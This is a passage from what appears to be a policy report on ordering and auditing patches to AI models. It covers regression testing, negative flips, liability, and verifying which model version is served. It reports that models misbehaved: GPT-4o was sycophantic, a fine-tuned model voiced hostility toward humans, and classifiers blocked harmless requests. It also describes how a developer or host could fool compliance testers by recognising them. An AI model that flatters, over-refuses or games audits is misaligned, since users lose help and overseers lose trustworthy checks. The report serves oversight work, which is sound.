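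CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch between files of this type, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier file, including the ones in the tests, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the July 19 additions required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows. The company's automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that all 21 values would be present.

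CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent the small files to everyone at once because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. An emergency update to an AI model's safety classifier would have the same purpose, so its developer would have the same reason to skip a staged release. CrowdStrike has since started releasing the small files in stages too.

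Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines to come back online. A developer can usually restore a hosted model much faster.

### How faulty AI updates passed their tests

AI developers have also released faulty updates that had passed their tests.

| Update | Checks it passed | Why they missed the fault | Time until the company reversed it |
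|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Automated tests and a trial with some users | None of them measured sycophancy | About 5 days |
| Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | Several weeks of internal testing | The set of tests was too narrow | 4 days |

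Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they couldn't point to a bad score, because no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

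An A/B test is a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the user data look good. An authority that orders a patch for a behavioural fault should likewise ask for a direct measurement of that fault rather than accept user ratings.

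The Claude Code bug was hard to find because Anthropic was running two unrelated experiments that partly hid it from staff. The company took more than a week to identify the cause. Two other changes were making the product worse for different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to point to a general decline. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that the public gets. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 didn't, so AI reviewers may catch some regressions that people miss.

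Testing a patch on one kind of hardware may not be enough. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and its three infrastructure bugs of 2025 caused different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ reported that one bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another began corrupting answers on August 25, and Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 that it had put mitigations in place for all three. If an order covers a model with several hosts, each host should repeat the tests on its own machines.

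### Side effects of retraining

Retraining can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users asked for insecure code for a security class.

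No developer would deliberately repair a model with such examples, so this is an extreme case. But it means that a developer who retrains a model to write better code needs to test more than its coding. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage. A regression of this kind may therefore take little training to repair once somebody notices it.

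Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, can also make the model worse at answering harmless questions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that models could fail on such questions merely because they contained a word from the forgotten subject. A model that has unlearned dangerous virology might, for example, do badly on a question about hospital budgets that mentions a coronavirus. Testers should therefore include many harmless questions that use the vocabulary of the removed subject. An ordinary general knowledge test contains few of them, so its average score could hide the problem.

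### False alarms from a new classifier

Adding a classifier doesn't change a model's weights, but it can block answers that people used to get. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests its June 2026 classifier blocks than the old one did. Some false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

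Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for everything else. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The August 7 update reduced these substitutions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing in November recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

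These improvements suggest that many of the false alarms were avoidable, given enough time. An authority could accept a crude classifier in the first days after an order and require a better one within a couple of months. But all these figures are relative, so they don't show how many harmless questions are still blocked. If a classifier wrongly blocked 10% of biology questions, an 85% reduction would still leave 1.5%. Blocking fewer requests is also an improvement only if the classifier still catches the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but an authority would want to see both how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it misses dangerous ones.

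Users can help find false alarms only if they can see them. Fable 5 also launched with limits on helping people develop leading language models, and users couldn't tell when these limits applied. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that is 3,000 requests, and the users who sent them might have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. An ordered classifier should tell users when it blocks something, unless the message would help attackers.

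### When the average hides the damage

Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and both get 90% right. The patch seems to have done no harm. The individual results could still look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

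The patch broke 40 cases and repaired 40 others. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, a term that Yan and colleagues used in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). The negative flip rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of all cases, so here it is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. The new score is the old score minus the broken share plus the repaired share:

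90% − 4% + 4% = 90%

If all 40 broken cases involve converting units of insulin, a diabetes clinic has lost the function it was paying for, even though the developer's overall score hasn't changed. An authority could therefore set different limits for different kinds of case, such as no confirmed negative flips on questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, and up to 2% on requests for recipes or poems.

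Some negative flips happen by chance. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each case right on every run, two runs of the same version would produce negative flips in about 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1). Real models are usually more consistent, because they get some cases right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Testers can measure the rate of chance flips by running the old version twice. If 3% of all cases are right on the first run and wrong on the second, a 4% negative flip rate for the patch is mostly noise, but if only 0.5% are, the patch caused most of the flips. Running every flipped case another ten times on both versions would show which ones the patch broke.

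### How many tests are enough

Testers can never prove that a fault has gone, but they can put an upper limit on how often it still occurs. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.1%.

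One failure in those 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. Even 0.1% may be far too high, because a chatbot that is asked a million questions about medicines a day could give 1,000 dangerous answers.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers who run one question three thousand times learn very little about how the model handles other questions. The assumption fails for jailbreaks, because attackers keep searching until a prompt works rather than choosing prompts at random. For these attacks, testers do better to hire skilled attackers and record how much time and money each jailbreak takes.

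Detecting a small rise in false alarms takes many more trials. Suppose the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and the new one 0.2%. Testers would need about 23,500 harmless requests for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers compared refusals on 5,000 real conversations with and without their safeguards. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a rise to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. If a service had 10 million users a day and each made one request, the same rise would mean up to 38,000 extra refusals a day.

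### A procedure for an ordered patch

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. In 500 of them it recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and about five people a day take the overdose. An authority orders the developer to correct this. The developer could test its patch in five steps. The times given for each step are rough estimates for a company that has already automated most of its tests.

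| Step | What the developer does | Time | If the deadline is six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the defect | Puts the reported questions to the old version many times and records how often it fails | About an hour | Do it in full |
| Test close variants | Changes the medicine, the units, the patient's age, the wording and the language | Hours to a day | Start with the most common medicines |
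| Run a fixed regression suite | Gives both versions the same large set of cases and counts negative flips | Hours, or days if doctors must check the answers | Run the cases where an error could kill someone |
| Release in stages | Gives the patch to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and everyone | Days | Protect everyone with a temporary block first |
| Set a rollback trigger | Writes down which results will stop the release, and who can stop it | Minutes | Do it in full |

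Testers first reproduce the defect in the old version, because a patch can seem to work when the tests never triggered the fault. If the old version gives the overdose in 20 of 1,000 runs of one question, 3,000 runs of the patched version without an overdose are strong evidence that the patch works for that question. But if the old version also gives no overdose in 1,000 runs, the same result from the patched version proves little.

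Testing variants of the reported example shows whether the developer has fixed the fault or only that example. A patch might correct a dose in milligrams but leave it wrong in millilitres. This step is hard to shorten safely because the first reports rarely describe the whole problem.

The regression suite should stay the same from one version to the next, or the results won't be comparable. But a developer that trains the model on the suite's questions can score very well without making the model safer, so an outside tester should keep some of the cases secret. Each new incident should also lead to new cases. After its crash, CrowdStrike added tests that require a specific value in every field, which would have caught the missing field.

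Staged release conflicts with a deadline more than any other step, because users still waiting for the patch have the defective version. If the developer spends a day each at 1%, 10% and 50% of users, about 12 people will take an overdose during those three days. Releasing the patch to everyone at once would also expose everyone to any new fault. The developer can avoid most of this dilemma by first making the chatbot decline all questions about doses and refer people to a pharmacist, a crude block that might take a few hours. It can then release the real repair in stages, while users who don't have it yet lose some answers but are safe from the overdose.

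The block also provides a fallback if the repair fails. Users should return to it rather than to the previous version, which the authority has ordered off the market. The rollback trigger should be specific, such as one confirmed tenfold dose or a rise in refusals of harmless medical questions from 1% to 2%.

Releasing a patch in stages catches common faults much better than rare ones. When 1% of users have the patch, the developer sees 100,000 conversations a day. A new fault that appears once in a million conversations then has about a 90% chance of not appearing on the first day. The developer therefore has to keep watching for faults after everyone has the patch.

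An authority could write these steps into an order by setting two deadlines, one in hours for stopping the harm and another in days or weeks for a tested repair. The 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order should be enough for all five in most cases. The authority could also agree on the tests with developers before anything goes wrong, as the FDA does with plans for changing medical devices.

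A patch should have to be better than both the defect and the temporary block, but it shouldn't have to be free of regressions, or developers would hardly ever finish one. By that standard, Anthropic's June classifier was probably acceptable despite its extra false alarms, since the alternative was no Fable 5. The developer shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a patch meets the standard. The FDA's 2002 guidance calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and recommends independent evaluation, especially when the risk is high.

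### Who answers for a compelled patch

Suppose the patch overcorrects, and the chatbot starts recommending doses too small to work. Some patients get worse and sue. The developer says it was only obeying an order, and the authority says it never ordered a bad patch.

American consumer law gives the developer's argument little weight. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that complies with the Commission's rules or orders can still be liable under state law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does excuse a maker that proves the defect was due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. This defence should be strong if the authority dictated the exact change, but much weaker if it only demanded a result and the developer chose how to achieve it.

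Two US Supreme Court decisions on medicine labels make a similar distinction. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that federal approval of its label protected it from a patient's lawsuit. It lost because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), makers of generic drugs won because federal law required their labels to match the original drug's, so they couldn't change them on their own. By analogy, a developer that was free to write a better patch would probably remain liable, while one that had to install a particular system prompt word for word might not.

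An order that dictates the patch could therefore leave injured people with nobody to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally protects the government from claims over officials' policy judgements, and choosing an emergency remedy would probably count as such a judgement. This is a good reason for orders to specify results and leave the method to the developer. If officials must dictate the method, Congress could set up a fund for people harmed by the patch. It did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, and that programme pays for certain injuries without requiring proof of fault.

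Deadlines make it harder to decide who is responsible for regressions, because a developer may know that six hours isn't long enough to test a patch properly. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for the tests it had time to run, and the authority for the ones it left no time for. For this to work, before the patch goes out, the developer should have to give the authority a written list of the tests it skipped and the regressions it knows about. If the authority then insists on the deadline, a court can see who took the risk. The developer would also have less reason to hide a bad result.

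Companies that build products on the model have the weakest position. If a law firm's document assistant starts missing contract clauses after a compelled patch, the firm will complain first to the assistant's maker, which neither wrote the patch nor had a chance to refuse it. A temporary block would at least give the maker a few days to test the repaired version on its own documents before its customers have to rely on it.

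## Checking compliance and measuring whether recalls work

After a developer installs an ordered patch, the authority still has to check that the patch reached everyone and that the fault has stopped. Car regulators have the best records on both, and their experience suggests that a remedy can reach nearly every product without removing the hazard. It is much harder to determine whether the threat of a recall makes companies more careful in the first place.

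### How many products get the remedy

The completion rate is the share of recalled products that are actually repaired, returned or disabled. NHTSA leaves out vehicles that makers report as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise out of reach. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), by the fifth quarter of each recall, major makers of cars and light trucks had remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The annual rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022.

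Owners of older cars are much less likely to bring them in, partly because they no longer visit a dealer for servicing. The completion rate also fell with delay, from roughly 80% when the maker offered a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect to roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year.

Recalls of household goods do far worse. At a 2017 workshop, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff put the overall correction rate at about 65% for recalls from around 2013 to 2016, but at 6% for products that consumers already had. The overall rate is higher because shops can pull unsold stock. There seems to be no comparable published rate for medical devices, and the FDA can end a recall that hasn't reached every device.

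| Recalls | How the fix arrives | Share remedied |
|---|---|---|
| Major carmakers, 2010–2022 | Usually a visit to a dealer | 61% by the fifth quarter |
| Recalls with no vehicle over three years old, 2018–2022 | Usually a visit to a dealer | 84% by the fifth quarter |
| Household goods in consumers' hands, about 2013–2016 | The owner has to respond | 6% |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2,031,220 cars, December 2023 | Over the air | 98.4% by the fifth quarter |
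| Tesla hood sensor software, 1,849,638 cars, 2024 | Over the air | 98.9% by the fifth quarter |
| Waymo school bus software, 3,067 cars, December 2025 | The company updates its own fleet | 100% before it filed the recall |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla's Autopilot update had remedied 89.7% of the recalled cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) gives similar figures for the hood recall. Teslas are newer than the average recalled car, so 84% is a fairer comparison than 61%, but the gap is still large.

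These figures come from the manufacturers, and NHTSA says it can't verify them. Tesla also reported that none of its two million Autopilot cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported in two years, which is hard to believe. Some of the 23,728 cars still without the update have probably been wrecked.

The developer of a hosted model runs the model itself, much as Waymo runs its own robotaxis. The developer can reach a completion rate near 100% within a day, so an authority would learn very little from that rate alone.

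### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. NHTSA investigated it and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) notes that Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, after discussions with the agency. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out an update that changed how drivers turn the system on and how it keeps them alert.

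On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

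NHTSA had also tested updated cars. With the camera that watches the driver covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is stronger evidence against the remedy than the 20 crashes, because nobody expected the update to prevent every crash, and we can't tell whether crashes had become rarer without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

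NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years later. It is therefore officially unresolved whether the remedy worked, even though nearly every car has it.

An AI developer could make the same mistake as Tesla by offering a stricter safety classifier as a setting that business customers can turn off. It could then report that 100% of customers had received the classifier, even though those with the riskiest products had turned it off.

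### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless cars went around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The agency thought there had probably been earlier incidents, because it estimated that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week.

Waymo found that its software sometimes prioritized not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped for a bus. The company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 related citations from September 25 to November 14, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles.

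The violations continued. By mid-January the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24, the latest on January 12, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the January 12 case. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

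The update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this violation, because a person outside the car made the error. Similarly, if a developer retrains a hosted model to refuse a dangerous request but a customer uses the system prompt to tell it to comply, tests of the model alone may miss the fault.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026). The query was still at an early stage in early December, and Bot Mutiny (2026) notes that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

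Saying that "most" incidents came after the update can mislead, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the nine months after, 60% would have come after it, yet the monthly rate would have halved. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because the total is redacted in the public version of NHTSA's filing. A halved rate would still be a poor result for a remedy meant to make the cars stay stopped, but it would be different from no improvement at all.

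Similar faults can also return under a new recall number. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026). By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026). The causes may differ, but a regulator that tracked each recall separately could record both as completely successful even if cars were still driving into closed roads.

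A Tesla braking problem had a better outcome. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into 695,000 cars that slowed down unexpectedly, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. The Chinese news service 钛媒体 (2026) reports that complaints fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. A fall this steep over four years is reasonable evidence that the problem became much rarer, though owners may also have grown tired of complaining.

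### Do recalls make companies more careful?

Most of the research on whether recalls work is about cars. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied carmakers that sold in the United States between 1966 and 1999 and found that voluntary recalls led to a larger drop in later government-mandated recalls than mandated ones did. This is probably because a company that chooses to act looks harder for the cause than one that is forced to.

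*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) covers 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011. Brands that recalled more vehicles went on to have fewer recalls and injuries, partly because their cars became more reliable.

Both results are encouraging, but neither proves that the threat of a recall changes conduct. A brand that has an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, whatever the regulator does. Recall counts also depend on both how many defects a company has and how willing it is to admit them, so a company that hides defects can look as if it has improved. And all American carmakers are subject to the same law, so there is no comparison group that doesn't face the threat of a recall.

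The effect of penalties is also hard to measure. In May 2014 General Motors agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum, for reporting a deadly ignition switch defect too late. Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States that year, up from about 22 million the year before. The penalty and the scandal probably pushed companies to report faults they would otherwise have kept quiet about, which is a good result even though it made their cars look worse. But GM was also working through a backlog of old defects, and recalls of Takata's exploding airbags were growing, so the penalty's effect is unclear.

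The findings on voluntary recalls suggest giving an AI developer the chance to diagnose and repair a fault itself before an authority dictates the remedy. They don't count against a power to compel recalls, because that power may be why many companies volunteer.

Researchers have hardly any enforcement cases involving AI models to study yet. The United States has issued few orders to delete models, and the European Commission has not fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A useful study would need incident counts collected by someone other than the developers, starting before a recall law took effect. Otherwise, more complete reporting under the new law could be mistaken for a decline in safety.

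### Checking which model is running

An authority that orders a change to a hosted model has to use records, the machines running the model or the model's answers to work out which version customers are getting, whereas a car inspector can look at the replaced part.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | How much traffic each version handled | Whether the logs are complete and honest |
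| Hashes of the weights | That a file is exactly the approved one | Whether the servers use that file, and whether it is safe |
| On-site inspection | What the inspected machines are running that day | What runs tomorrow, or at another host |
| Repeated tests through the API | Whether the fault still appears in the testers' answers | Whether other customers get the same version |
| Statistical comparison | That two services answer differently | Whether the difference matters |

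The easiest records to check first are the developer's logs, which can show how many requests went to the defective version each hour and which customers sent them. The developer could leave some requests out, so an auditor should compare the logs with records kept for other purposes, such as customers' bills. If the bills cover 10.4 million requests and the logs only 10 million, the developer has to explain the other 400,000.

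A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so an authority can record the hash of the approved weights and check it again later without keeping a copy of the model. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the safety classifier or the routing, which need their own hashes or records. A compressed copy of the model will also fail the check, even if it behaves almost identically.

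Inspectors can check whether the servers use the approved file by computing the hash from what a machine has loaded. They only need to check a random sample of machines. If 2% of a developer's 5,000 servers still run the defective version, an inspector who picks 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector has to choose the machines and give little warning, because a developer that knew which ones would be checked could fix those first.

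Testers can check compliance through the API without access to the developer's premises. Each day, they ask the questions that triggered the fault and count the failures. A developer that recognises the testers could send their requests to the safest version of the model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Testers should therefore use ordinary paid accounts in several countries and with every company that hosts the model.

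Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) offers a way to check whether an API is serving the model it claims to serve. A tester puts the same prompts several times to a trusted reference copy and to the API, then measures how similar the answers are. One simple measure is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The test combines three averages:

difference = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

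If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and also 0.6 between them, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.6) = 0, as it should be for the same model. If the similarity between the groups is only 0.5, the difference is 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the difference, repeating the whole process many times. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two models' answers differ.

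With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of catching an altered model. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. A host may have compressed the weights to save money or changed a setting, so a difference doesn't prove cheating.

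*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied this test to unofficial resellers, alongside fingerprinting, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify "faithful serving", because the test checks only the answers sampled.

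In a recall, the test would be most useful for finding hosts that still serve the defective version of an open-weight model, because anyone can run a reference copy. For a closed model, the authority would need the developer to supply a reference copy. The prompts also have to target the fault. If a patch changes only how a model answers questions about insulin, the old and new versions will look the same on mathematics problems.

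None of these checks is enough alone, but each makes it harder to cheat on the others. A developer that wanted to keep a defective version running would have to falsify its logs, keep inspectors away from the machines running it and recognise every tester. Fraud is probably less common than honest mistakes, such as a forgotten server or a pinned snapshot, and even simple checks should catch most of these mistakes.

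### The audit in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Department of Homeland Security to verify a company's confirmation that it has carried out an emergency order. The department would have to do this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is the data that a running system records about itself. The company would have to preserve this data and the model's weights, so investigators should have something to examine. The department could also demand documents and question people under oath.

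This is a stronger check than car recalls get, since NHTSA largely relies on the makers' own counts. But the bill sets no deadline for the audit and doesn't say how thorough it must be, so a quick look at one day's logs might be enough. If the company never confirms that it has complied, no audit is required, although the department could still investigate and impose fines.

The audit would also establish only whether the company had obeyed the order. If the department told a developer to disable one tool and the model then did the same damage another way, the developer would still pass. In its inquiries into Tesla and Waymo, NHTSA examines whether the remedy works, but the bill provides for no equivalent inquiry.

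Under the bill, a trivial ("de minimis") violation, or one caused by a technical defect, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That seems fair for a missed log entry, but the bill doesn't define "de minimis", so a company might argue that leaving 1% of its traffic on the defective version for four weeks qualifies.

The public might never learn the audit's findings. The department must report each order to Congress, but the bill doesn't require that report to include the findings, and it exempts the company's nonpublic information from freedom of information requests. Some secrecy is sensible when the order concerns a jailbreak, but a short public statement of what share of the service had changed, and by when, would reveal little sensitive information.

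### Measuring the recall of a model

An authority could judge a model recall mainly by the share of traffic moved off the defective version, how often the fault recurs, and how long the correction takes. The share of traffic moved is the closest equivalent to a car recall's completion rate. The recurrence rate shows whether the remedy works. It should count harm of the same kind even if a later version causes it in a new way.

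The example chatbot recommends a tenfold overdose in 500 of its 10 million daily conversations. Suppose a clinic app accounts for 100,000 of those conversations and 100 of the overdose recommendations, because its users ask about doses far more often than other people do. Suppose also that the app's maker has pinned the app to an old snapshot of the model.

The authority orders the developer to stop the dangerous advice within six hours and to install a tested repair within two weeks. After five hours, the developer makes the chatbot decline all questions about doses, but the block doesn't cover the pinned snapshot. On day 14 it replaces the block with a repair that still fails once in a million conversations. On day 20 somebody notices that the clinic app hasn't been repaired, and the developer moves it to the repaired version.

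| | Before the order | After 6 hours | Day 14 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic off the defective version | 0% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Dangerous answers a day | 500 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 50 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

By the first evening, 99% of the traffic had moved, but a fifth of the dangerous answers remained. An authority that looked only at traffic might have closed the case then. Over the 20 days, the chatbot would give about 2,140 dangerous answers, 2,000 of them in the clinic app, compared with 10,000 if nobody had acted. The time to correction was therefore five hours for most users and 20 days for the people most at risk, and an average of the two would hide the longer delay.

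The authority could have found the clinic app much sooner by testing each large product separately. The app failed in one conversation per thousand, so 3,000 realistic test conversations would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The repaired version fails too rarely for this method to work, so the authority would have to rely on automated monitoring of real conversations and on reports from users and doctors.

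The order should also set limits that testers can check, and require a count of how many harmless medical questions the chatbot refuses, since a model that refuses everything would have a recurrence rate of zero. If people can download the weights, these measures cover only the copies that companies host.

Waymo's violations continued for weeks after its update was complete, so an authority shouldn't close a case on the day the repair is released. It could require daily figures for the first two weeks and monthly figures for the next six months, and have the developer repeat the dose tests on every new version released during that period. It should publish both the number of conversations and the number of failures, so that outsiders can tell whether the fault has become rarer.
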